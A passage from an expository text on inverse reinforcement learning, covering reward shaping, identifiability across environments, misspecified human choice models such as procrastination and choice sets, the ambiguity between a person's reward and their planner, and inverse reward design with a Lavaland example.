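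A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem. Shaping can add 90 points to the first step of a detour and subtract 100 from the second. These cancel for a person with a discount factor of 0.9, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. A robot that plans with 0.95 gets 90 − 95 = −5, so it may avoid a detour the person would have taken. Multiplying the potential by a hundred makes this error larger than anything the person cares about.

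### Adversarial IRL and the ant

One way to limit the damage is to restrict the form of the reward so that it can't include shaping. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) does this with a method called AIRL, which trains a policy to behave like the demonstrator and a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier contains a reward term and a separate shaping term. If the reward term can depend only on the state, the shaping ends up in the other term, which the designer discards.

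The restriction would help in the house with the plates, because a person who got points merely for being in the doorway would stop there, and this person walks on. The restriction would fail for someone who cares about the action itself, such as the effort of taking a step.

The best-known test of such methods, described in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), uses a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The researchers learn a reward from a healthy ant running forward, disable the ant's two front legs, and train a new policy on the learned reward. The disabled ant can't move sideways and has to find a different gait, so copying the healthy ant's leg movements doesn't work. A second test moves the central wall of a small maze, so the agent must take another path to the same goal.

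Fu and colleagues reported that AIRL greatly outperformed earlier methods when the dynamics changed. The team behind *f-IRL* (2020) couldn't match that performance when they ran AIRL, so they compared their own method with the published figures. They learned a reward from 16 runs of the healthy ant, and their disabled ant crawled forward using its two bad legs as supports. This shows that a reward can still work after a large change in the robot's body. But "run forward" is an unusually easy reward to carry over, since it means the same thing for a body with two working legs as for one with four.

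### Watching in more than one environment

If the robot had also watched the person in the house where the cupboard and the doorway were swapped, it would have seen the person step left. The reward function that assigns 0.9 to "forward from the table" predicts a step forward, so that observation would have ruled it out. Observing the person in varied environments is the main safeguard against shaping.

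Rolland and colleagues give the exact condition under which two environments are enough. They assume that the reward is the same in both and that people in both follow the logit. Each environment then yields its own version of the formula above, with its own unknown v, and the two versions must give the same reward for every state and action. With |S| states and |A| actions, that makes |S| × |A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward changes no behaviour. The data therefore determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of the equations has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that 2|S| − 1 of the equations are independent.

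Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can check the rank condition before watching anybody. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was the required 35 every time. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-square grid, in which a move went to a random neighbouring square 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other. Watching two people in the same grid who differed only in their discount factors also worked. However, small errors in the transition probabilities can change the rank, so a designer who has only estimated them needs a margin of safety.

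The robot can't infer some rewards however many people it watches. The weather, for example, is an exogenous variable, meaning that nothing the person does affects it. A person who loves sunshine and one who hates it will carry plates in the same way, and the rank condition fails for any number of environments. This ignorance does no harm as long as the robot can't affect the weather either, but it would matter if the robot were choosing where the person should live.

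A robot often doesn't need to know the whole reward. Observing someone in two environments is enough to plan in a third if watching them in the third would teach the robot nothing more about the reward. Rolland and colleagues express this as another rank condition. They tested it on a grid with wind, where the reward is never fully identifiable. After watching four people under four different patterns of wind, the system could plan optimally for any other pattern. In a 400-state model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but observing firms at two low volatilities, 0.02 and 0.04, was enough to predict investment at a volatility of 0.6.

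Knowing the form of the reward also helps. Once the researchers assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, they could recover it exactly. How much this assumption helps depends on whether the list of features is right.

### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations take up people's time, but changing the environment may take little effort. A robotics lab can alter an object's weight or friction in minutes, and a driving simulator can make the road wet. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the system choose the environment for each demonstration.

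The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the person chooses according to the logit model with a known amount of noise. For each available environment, the system calculates how much the best behaviour would change if each weight changed slightly. A demonstration reveals nothing about a weight if changing it wouldn't affect the best behaviour in that environment, but a few demonstrations are enough if the behaviour would change a lot.

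The algorithm first goes through all the environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the weights, which it needs to calculate how informative each environment would be. Then, before each new demonstration, it picks the environment that would reveal most about the weights that are still most uncertain, and it updates its estimate afterwards. In the house with the plates, another trip through the old doorway would probably reveal little, so the algorithm would be more likely to request a demonstration in the rebuilt house.

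After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the regret in any environment, including ones outside the set, is at most roughly

C₁/(n × m) + C₂ × g × B².

C₁ depends on how many independent directions of the reward the available environments can reveal and on how noisy the demonstrations are. It does not depend on the number of environments, although a larger set makes the first phase longer. B is the largest size the weights could have, and g measures how strongly the best behaviour in the new environment depends on weights that no available environment reveals, so g is zero for environments in the set. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The guarantee assumes that the first phase uses no more than half the rounds and that m is not too large.

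Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each system received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and then acted in 1,000 new ones. The table shows the worst regret, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly varied" sets, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree. In the "unevenly varied" sets, some were nearly identical and others were unlike the rest.

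| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice, both phases | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| An earlier active method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

In the evenly varied sets, most of the gain came from using more than one environment. Choosing the environments carefully mattered more when some were redundant. The bottom two rows show that, with demonstrations from a single environment, the learned reward did worse than plain copying. These results count against the usual argument for IRL, which is that a learned reward carries over to new situations better than copied behaviour does.

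In another experiment, the person looked for one of three goals in 49-square mazes, which the system could choose from a set of 100. When the system chose actively, without the first phase, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same regret as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often picked mazes that nobody could solve because walls blocked off every goal. In such a maze, a person who follows the logit model wanders at random, and from this the system can learn that no ordinary square is better than another.

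The version without a first phase did best in these tests, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. All the environments were small, and the simulated people behaved exactly as the model assumed. When a demonstrator falls short of that behaviour, the theory adds an error proportional to the shortfall.

### When there is only one environment to learn from

A hospital can't rearrange its patients to find out what its doctors value. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the system has expert behaviour from one environment but only data on how a second one works. Inferring the reward from the first environment and then planning with it in the second carries any error in the fitted reward into the plan. The researchers instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the main effect of errors from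 imperfect fitting. Errors from having too little data on either environment remain.

They tested the joint method on a simulator of patients with sepsis, with 128 states and 8 combinations of treatments. With 2,500 episodes of expert treatment and 25,000 from the second environment, it cut the average squared error in the estimated value of each state from 83.4 to 6.7. The regret fell much less, from 0.171 to 0.168, because poor estimates can still lead to nearly the same treatments.

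This method resolves the ambiguity that shaping creates only by assuming an answer, since the designer has to state in advance what one reference action is worth in every state. In the experiment, the reference action was giving no treatment. If going untreated is much worse in some states than the designer assumed, the inferred reward will contain a shaping term, which can lead the system to choose badly once the treatments work differently.

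Lazzati and Metelli (2025) ask what a system should do when it has neither more data nor a trustworthy assumption of that sort. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, they sort existing methods by how each chooses among the rewards that fit. Many methods pick one arbitrarily, which works if it happens to be right. Cautious planners guard against the worst candidate, as in the Lavaland case. Lazzati and Metelli propose taking the average, or centroid, of a bounded set of rewards that fit.

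For a person who acts optimally, the average gives 1 point for each action the person took in the states they visited, and 0 for the other actions in those states. For a person who follows the sequential logit, the average is log π(a|s), so a common action gets a higher reward than a rare one. A system can compute this quickly from the demonstrations alone.

But a reward of this kind mostly favours repeating the same actions. The researchers tested it on a grid where the four movement commands worked in reverse, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policy tended to replay the commands that the person had given in the original grid, even though they now moved the agent the opposite way. This would have been correct if the person had cared about which commands they gave, but most people care about where they end up, and that preference can't be found in the data or the average.

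### Bounds on behaviour after a shift

Sometimes an observer only needs to rule out a few possibilities. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an agent's behaviour in one environment implies about its behaviour in another. They consider an AI agent that maximises a known utility between 0 and 1 and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed. The observer doesn't know what the agent believes about how the world works elsewhere.

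In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the records, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Among those patients, A always works and B works half the time. The AI then treats patients who all take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. It seems obvious that the AI will choose A.

The records don't show how the other 60% would respond if a drug fixed their blood pressure, so the agent may believe anything about them, from complete failure to complete success. It may therefore put the success rate of A anywhere between 0.4 and 1, and that of B anywhere between 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. B could be better by as much as 0.4, or A by as much as 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the records equally well and recommend opposite treatments.

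An observer can rule out a treatment only if its best possible result is worse than the other treatment's worst possible result. If p is the share of patients who already had the blood pressure in question, ruling out B requires p > 0.5p + (1 − p), so p must be above two-thirds. The more often the old environment resembled the new one, the more the observer can learn from the old behaviour. Observations from several environments also narrow the range of possible results. If the agent knows only that something has changed, no record of its past behaviour lets the observer rule out either treatment.

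The calculation doesn't depend on the agent being a machine, so the same limit applies when a robot predicts what a person will do. The robot might know exactly how much the person wants to reach the kitchen and still fail to predict which door they will use, because it doesn't know where the person thinks the new door leads.

These are worst-case bounds, and only knowledge from a source other than the agent's behaviour can tighten them. For example, a doctor who knows how the second drug works could exclude many of the beliefs that the calculation allows.

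### Features that never vary

Suppose the person with the plates has a bad knee, and every house available for demonstrations has only one floor. The robot can choose which doors are open, where the walls stand and which cupboards are swapped, but no arrangement will reveal how much the person dislikes stairs. The second term in the bound of Villin and colleagues, which further demonstrations do not reduce, covers this case. The robot then moves to a house with stairs and a lift. When asked to plan the person's quickest way to bed, it sends them up the stairs instead of to the lift.

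Features that always vary together cause the same difficulty. If the kitchen is the only tiled room in every house observed, "reach the kitchen" and "reach the tiles" predict the same behaviour in all of them, and the robot may again deliver plates to a tiled bathroom in a new house. Observing more houses doesn't help if they all come from the same builder and only their kitchens are tiled.

The rank conditions detect this problem only if the state description already includes the missing feature. If the designer never thought of stairs, the description will omit them, and the reward may pass the test as fully identified. The algorithm can choose well among the houses it is given, but someone has to realise that one of them should have stairs.

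## Alice and the late paper: inference with a wrong model of the chooser

The robot with the plates had a correct model of how the person chose, whether they took the best route or followed the logit model. Its problem was that many reward functions fitted the same trips. Real people also put things off, overlook options and misjudge their chances. A system that doesn't allow for this can infer the wrong utility function even from a complete record of what they did.

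Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes one tedious day, which lowers her utility by 1, and finishing it raises her utility by R. Submitting early is very slightly better than submitting late. She waits eight days and writes the paper on the ninth. A system is given the utility lost by writing and has to estimate R from her behavior.

If Alice were perfectly rational, her choice on the first day would show whether R is above 1. The work is equally tedious on any day, so she would do it at once if the paper were worth the trouble and never if it weren't. The logit model allows for some noise, but a noisily optimal Alice who cares about the paper gains nothing by waiting, so her probability of waiting is at most 1/2 on any given day and at most 1/64 for six days in a row. Suppose an Alice who hardly cares would wait on 90% of days, which makes six in a row 53% likely. A system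 that began with even odds would then put the odds that she hardly cares at 34 to 1 or more, a probability of at least 97%.

A fuller calculation that also estimates how noisy Alice's choices are gives similar confidence by day six. When she writes the paper on day nine, the calculation treats her whole record as noise, and its estimate of R returns to roughly where it began.

A common explanation of procrastination is hyperbolic discounting, in which a cost or reward d days away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its size. Take k = 1 and R = 12, and suppose the reward arrives five days after the deadline no matter when Alice finishes. On day one, working today feels like a cost of 1 and working tomorrow feels like 0.5. The reward is the same either way, so she waits, intending to start the next day. She makes the same comparison every morning until day nine, when she can no longer put the work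 off. The reward then feels like 12/6 = 2, which is more than the cost of 1, so she works.

A second choice model allows for procrastination. Its prior assigns 50% to an Alice who hardly cares, 25% to a noisily optimal Alice who cares, and 25% to an Alice who cares but procrastinates, waiting on 90% of days. After six days of waiting, the probability that she cares falls from 50% to 34%, compared with 3% or less under the first model.

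### Permission to decline

On the evening of day six, Alice lets her assistant answer her email and withdraw her from commitments. An editor writes to ask whether to keep a place for her paper. Suppose the paper is worth 12 to Alice if she cares about it and 0.5 if she doesn't. Subtracting 1 for the work of writing it leaves 11 or −0.5. Under the first model, the probability that she cares is 3%, so keeping the place has an expected utility of 0.03 × 11 − 0.97 × 0.5 = −0.2. Withdrawing scores 0, so the assistant withdraws. Alice does care, so the regret is 11. Under the second model, the probability is 34% and keeping the place has an expected utility of 3.4, so the assistant keeps it even though it thinks she probably doesn't care.

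The first model correctly predicted that Alice would wait. But withdrawing, unlike waiting, stops her from writing the paper later. A model that attributes her waiting to indifference gives the assistant no reason to treat the two differently. Withdrawing also prevents the assistant from seeing Alice write the paper on day nine, the one observation that might have corrected its model, so the assistant may decline the next invitation with even more confidence.

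### A straight line through a curve

The first model was misspecified, which Steinhardt defines in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* as having no setting of its parameters that matches the true distribution of the data. No value of R and no level of noise will make a noisily optimal person wait reliably for eight days and then work reliably on the ninth.

His illustration is a straight line fitted to a quadratic curve, such as y = x². If the data lie evenly between 0 and 2, the best-fitting line has a slope of 2. If they lie evenly between −2 and 0, the best slope is −2. More data from the same range only makes the estimate of that slope more precise. In overfitting, by contrast, the error comes from fitting noise in too little data, so more data reduces it. Here there is no true slope to find, and each line fits poorly away from its own data. At x = 10, the curve is at 100,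 while the first line predicts about 19.

In Alice's case, R corresponds to the slope. A system that observes only the first six days of each paper she writes will infer a low R, and one that observes only deadline days will infer a high R. Observing more papers in the same way would make each system more confident in its estimate.

Misspecification can also come from a variable missing from the data. Steinhardt describes a consumer who prefers cold drinks on warm days, but the dataset doesn't record the temperature. Suppose the consumer picks a cold drink over a hot one 88% of the time on warm days and 12% on cold days, and half the days are warm. The overall share is 50%, so the logit model assigns the two drinks equal utility, although on any given day the consumer values one of them two units more than the other. If most of the data comes from summer, the fitted model favours cold drinks,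 and an assistant using it will keep ordering them in winter.

The model may also attribute the effect of warm weather to something else that coincides with it. If the shop discounts cold drinks every July, the model may greatly overestimate how much the consumer likes discounts, and an assistant relying on it would then order iced tea in a winter sale. A record of the temperature would help correct this error, but another ten years of purchases wouldn't. The same kind of error matters more in timber auctions, whose designers need the bidders' utility functions to predict bids under untried rules.

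### Ninety-nine dull days

A model that is right about what a person wants often predicts her behaviour better than one that is wrong, but the margin can be very small. Suppose a student revises for 99 days in order to pass an important exam on day 100. A model on which she simply enjoys revision predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the exam could get all 100 right, but if it wrongly predicts that she will take two days off from revising, it gets 98. A developer who picks the model with the higher score will then pick the one that is wrong about what she wants.

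The mistake harms Alice when her options change. If the university offers her a place without the exam, an assistant with the first model will turn it down so that she can go on revising. A more detailed record might have favoured the right model, for example by showing that she skips any topic not on the syllabus. But we can't rely on more detail to do this. In language modelling, systems that predicted each word from the few words before it scored better for a long time than systems that represented the grammar of the sentence, even though sentences do have grammar.

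### Options the person never had

A choice model also includes an assumption about what the person could have chosen. If Alice had been ill for eight days, her record would look exactly like procrastination, and a system that assumed she was free to work would again infer that she didn't care.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop stocks an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

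To find out which errors of this kind do the most harm, they simulated people demonstrating routes across grids with patches of lava. The robot inferred the reward from each demonstration while making a wrong assumption about which routes the person could have taken. Regret is measured against a robot that knew which routes were possible, so a negative number means the error happened to help.

| Routes the robot assumed | Could the person take the best route? | Mean regret |
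|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's and others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's and others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, because the robot usually ended up with the same plan anyway. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In the worst cases, the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the least bad. The robot didn't know about the worse route the person had turned down, and wrongly believed that shorter routes with less lava had been available. It therefore thought the person had picked the worst route, and inferred that they liked long routes through lava.

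Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the case in the last row less likely. This would not have helped with the peanuts, because the robot had already assumed more options than the shopper had. That case is in the fourth row, where the average harm is smaller but still real. They also suggest that the robot could check its list of options with the person. If the person does something the robot thought impossible, the robot at least learns that its list is wrong and can fall back on safe behaviour.

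### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't determine both a person's biases and their reward. So having the system infer both from behaviour alone doesn't solve the problem that nobody can list every human bias in advance.

They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the person if the planner, given the reward function, produces what the person does. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner can produce that same behaviour whatever reward function it is given. The table applies their main examples to Alice.

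| Reward | Planner | What an assistant maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| The paper matters and work is tedious (the intended pair) | Puts off costs | Help her finish the paper |
| Zero for everything | Does what Alice does, whatever the reward | Anything at all |
| 1 for whatever Alice does, 0 otherwise | Takes the highest immediate reward | Copy her, delays included |
| −1 for whatever Alice does, 0 otherwise | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Avoid whatever she would do |
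| The intended reward with its sign reversed | The intended planner, which first reverses the sign of any reward it receives | Make sure the paper is never finished |

The zero reward gives an assistant no guidance, so any harm would be accidental. Copying Alice would be safe in familiar situations but would never help her do better. The fourth reward would, by luck, have her write the paper on the first day, but it would also stop her eating breakfast or looking before she crosses the road. The last reward is the most dangerous, because an assistant that maximised it would work against everything she wants.

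All five pairs predict exactly the same behaviour, so the system could not rule out the wrong rewards even if it knew what Alice would do in every possible situation. The robot in the house could rule out wrong rewards by watching the person in a second house, because it knew how the person planned.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, following Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can compute Alice's behaviour from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, and another short program can turn that behaviour into the second, third or fourth pair in the table. Those pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. A program can turn the intended pair into the last one just by reversing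 two signs, so preferring the simpler pair doesn't separate Alice's wishes from their opposite. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

They also conjecture that the intended pair is more complex than the second, third and fourth, because a reasonable account of someone's biases would have to contain a great deal of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect appeared stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, which suggests that an account of their biases contains information that isn't in their behaviour. The argument depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the intended pair has the shortest program. They assume a "reasonable" language,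 but nobody has settled what that means.

The possible harm is large. Suppose the assistant can't tell whether the true reward is R or −R. If it is R, the assistant's regret is the best possible total of R minus the total it achieves. If it is −R, its regret is the total of R it achieves minus the worst possible total. The two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst totals, so whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half that difference in one of the two cases.

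A reward with the sign reversed could plausibly explain some people's choices. For example, a poker player with a very strong hand might call a confident opponent's bet because she wants the money and thinks, based on her cards, that she'll probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he probably has the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, and both explain the call. An observer could tell them apart by seeing whether she estimated her odds from the cards or from his manner. But that requires knowing which part of her thinking represents the cards, which an observer can't simply read off a human brain.

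People do infer each other's wishes and biases, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and which behaviour counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones will let a machine learn the rest from data.

### How accurate must a choice model be?

No normative assumption will describe a person perfectly, so it matters how much harm a small error does. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the standard choice models differ greatly in how well they tolerate error. A system that assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way. A system that assumes the logit model will still find the best policy for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. This covers a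 person who does the best thing 80% of the time and something random otherwise, but not Alice, whose most likely action on each of the first eight days is to wait. If the person is a logit chooser and the system is wrong only about how noisy their choices are, it will also rank all policies correctly.

Even a small error about discounting, however, can make the inferred reward very wrong. In their later paper, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (both rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders). Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor differs from the person's at all, the inferred reward can be at least about 0.5 away from the true one. The reason is again potential shaping, which cancels at only one discount factor. Two people whose rewards differ by shaping can behave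 identically, so the system must infer the same reward for both, even though their rewards can be far apart at any other discount factor. The same holds if the system is slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead to.

They also prove that inference with the logit isn't guaranteed to be robust to small errors in predicted behaviour. Someone who values tea 0.02 units above coffee picks tea 50.5% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.5% of the time, so an error of one percentage point can reverse the inferred ranking. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't fix this, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, with only a tiny real preference. This is less alarming than the result about discounting, since a person who barely prefers tea loses little by getting coffee. It becomes serious when someone's choices are so erratic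 that they barely reflect even important preferences.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they start with a bad case. When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, they can take any record of behaviour and construct a person who almost exactly fits the model but whose reward the system gets wrong by more than half the largest possible error. They do this by giving the person an odd fondness for precisely the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely in practice.

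Their main result assumes that one set of reward parameters θ fits the data best, and that the choice model and the person's real behaviour are both strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, this means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. An action that has become less likely as a parameter rises can't then become more likely as it rises further. Under these assumptions,

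expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's behaviour, averaged over the situations the person gets into. As the choice model improves, the bound on the error shrinks with it. Because the left side is squared, D has to fall to a quarter to halve the bound on the error itself.

The bound can be very loose. For a person who discounts more steeply than the model assumes, Hong and colleagues derive a bound on D from the two discount factors. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, a true discount factor of 0.9, and an assumed one of 0.95, the bound is 100. A model that gave all five actions equal probability would never have a D above log(5), or about 1.6. The formula shows that the error vanishes as the discount factors converge, but it guarantees little before then.

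Their experiments are more encouraging than that figure. In small grids, they simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated the chance of slipping off course, and small errors in the choice model led to small errors in the reward. They then asked ten people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the researchers added more of this human behaviour to a choice model that began as near-perfect play.

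The test used real human data, but it was easy. The system had to infer only one number, and the "human" behaviour came from a program trained to imitate all ten players at once. Blending also moves the model directly towards the right answer, whereas a developer who adds one bias at a time may not know which direction is right.

The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because they concern different settings and guarantees. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and want a guarantee that covers every case, so a single contrived counterexample defeats it. Hong and colleagues consider a few parameters, rule out ambiguity by assumption and average over possible records. They also measure error as the distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate criticise this measure because two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but lead to opposite behaviour, while multiplying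 a reward by a hundred moves it far away without changing the behaviour. Skalse and Abate add that a unique best fit is rare in practice, and that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails, and warn that relying on the bound in such a case could produce a catastrophically wrong reward without anyone knowing.

The encouraging results apply best when a few known features capture what the person wants. Restricting the reward to those features removes most of the counterexamples, including the ones built from shaping. But this helps only if the true reward is among the rewards that remain, which it wasn't for the lunch assistant.

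### Modelling the bias or learning it

The second model of Alice explicitly included a bias. This is the most direct safeguard against mistaken inferences, and it can also make choices more informative. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in different directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so a system that knows about the optimism can learn more from the optimist than from the rational person.

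This approach is weak because the designer has to think of the right bias. Suppose Alice delays because she fears bad reviews, and discounts no more steeply than anyone else. A model with hyperbolic discounting may fit her nine days well and still be wrong about what would help her. It might suggest an earlier deadline when she would rather have a friendly reader.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. They used a differentiable planner, a neural network that can be trained by gradient descent and can learn biases nobody has named. Learning the planner could give a better reward than assuming the wrong bias, but they lost far more by replacing an exact planning algorithm with the approximate, trainable one. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need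 a middle ground between learning from data and building in known biases.

That loss is technical, and better networks may have reduced it since 2019. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would still apply to a perfect network, which could fit Alice with any of the pairs in the table. Such a method needs a starting point that doesn't come from the person's choices alone. It might start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it only as far as the data require, or first learn the planner on tasks where the person's reward is already known. The second approach could mean watching how Alice handles deadlines when someone has offered her a fixed sum for finishing.

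### Bob's cigarettes

A misspecified model may have no true parameters to find, so Steinhardt proposes judging parameter settings by how well they predict across many counterfactual situations, not only those that produced the data. The line fitted to the curve would fail this test as soon as x left its original range.

The first model of Alice would fail it too. If someone offered to release her from the paper without penalty, an Alice who didn't care would accept, and the real Alice would probably refuse. If someone offered to hold £50 of her money and return it only if she finished a draft by day three, a procrastinator who knew her own habits might agree, while an indifferent Alice would have no reason to. Both offers would help distinguish between explanations in a way that watching her for six more days would not. But somebody has to make the offers, and a system usually can't observe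 most of the situations it would need to see. Steinhardt acknowledges that it's unclear how to train a model for situations that never occur.

Even a model that passed every such test could be wrong about what a person values. Bob has smoked for many years and would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may be in denial about his health, or he may believe that he would start again whatever he did. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a very wide range of situations, and an assistant that accepted it would offer him cigarettes at odd moments. Most people who knew Bob would say that he is addicted and that the assistant is harming him.

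One could defend the theory by saying that Bob does prefer to smoke, and that his wish to stop is a mistaken belief about his own preferences. The assistant would still face the same decision, because Bob may still be grateful to anyone who doesn't offer him a cigarette. Another suggestion is to give more weight to the choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, and less to impulsive ones, including much of what they click on online. Bob's choices after a month of reflection might well differ from his choices during a craving. But the rule that his reflective choices should count for more is a normative assumption, which a system couldn't have learned from watching him smoke.

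## Lavaland: a reward function treated as evidence

A designer can write a reward function herself instead of having a robot infer one from behaviour. The robot may still need to infer what she wants, because she writes the function with particular situations in mind and the robot may later encounter others.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer whose robot has to reach a target across dirt paths and lawns. She rewards it for arriving quickly and for keeping off the grass where possible. The robot behaves well on maps of dirt and grass, so she deploys it, and it comes to lava. She never thought to penalise lava, so a robot that optimises her reward function as written may drive into it.

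They propose that the robot treat the reward function she wrote (the proxy) as evidence about the true one. She chose the proxy because it worked on the maps she was considering. A function with a heavy penalty for lava would have worked equally well there, so her proxy is no evidence that lava is harmless. People interpret each other's words in a similar way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, because the speaker could easily have said "all". Inferring the true reward from the proxy and the training environment is called inverse reward design (IRD).

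### From the proxy to the true reward

Suppose the reward for a route is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of grass it crosses. Let w be the true weights, and let φ(proxy) be the average total of each feature when a robot follows the proxy in the training environment. Then w·φ(proxy), each total multiplied by its weight and summed, is the true reward the proxy would earn there. IRD assumes that the designer chooses among proxies by a version of the logit:

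P(proxy | w) = exp(β × w·φ(proxy)) / Z(w).

The number β is how good she is at designing rewards. At zero she picks a proxy at random, and at a high value she nearly always picks one of the best. Z(w) makes the probabilities of all the proxies she could have written add up to 1. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ(proxy)) / Z(w).

Suppose a training map has two routes to the target, one over two squares of grass and the other over four squares of dirt. For simplicity, suppose also that the designer had only two possible proxies, one for each route, and chose the one that sends the robot over the dirt. The robot's prior fixes the reward for each square of dirt at −1. It gives equal probability to rewards of −1 and −3 for each square of grass, and to −10, 0 and 10 for each square of lava. Let β be 1.

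If the penalty for grass is 3, the grass route scores −6 and the dirt route −4, so she would write the dirt proxy with probability exp(−4)/(exp(−4) + exp(−6)) = 0.88. If the penalty is 1, the grass route scores −2 and she would write the dirt proxy with probability 0.12. Her choice of the dirt proxy therefore raises the probability that the penalty is 3 from 50% to 88%.

Neither route contains lava, so each of the three values for lava's weight keeps a probability of one third. The lunch assistant had the same gap in its evidence about nuts, but the robot now explicitly records its uncertainty about lava.

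Z(w) was easy to calculate with two proxies. But a real designer could choose from an enormous number of proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out what behaviour it would produce. The robot can't leave Z(w) out, because a candidate that gave a million points to every route would then seem an excellent explanation of any proxy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first adds up the terms for a random sample of reward functions, and it worked better when the sum also included the candidate being evaluated. The second sums over routes through the training map instead, which turns the problem into Ziebart's version of IRL. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the proxy, treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward from those demonstrations. A higher β represents more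 confidence in the designer's choice of proxy.

### Planning for the worst case

The robot now reaches a map where the direct route crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses six squares of dirt.

| Lava's true weight | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | −6 |
| 0 | −2 | −6 |
| +10 | 8 | −6 |
| Average | −2 | −6 |
| Worst case | −12 | −6 |

A robot that maximises the average reward takes the direct route because the chance that lava is good cancels the chance that it is bad. The reward is a weighted sum, so averaging over many reward functions gives the same score as using one function with the average weights. The robot therefore acts as if lava were known to be neutral, and inferring a range of weights has made no difference. In the lunch example, by contrast, a small chance of an allergy could change the average because no chance of a benefit offset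 it.

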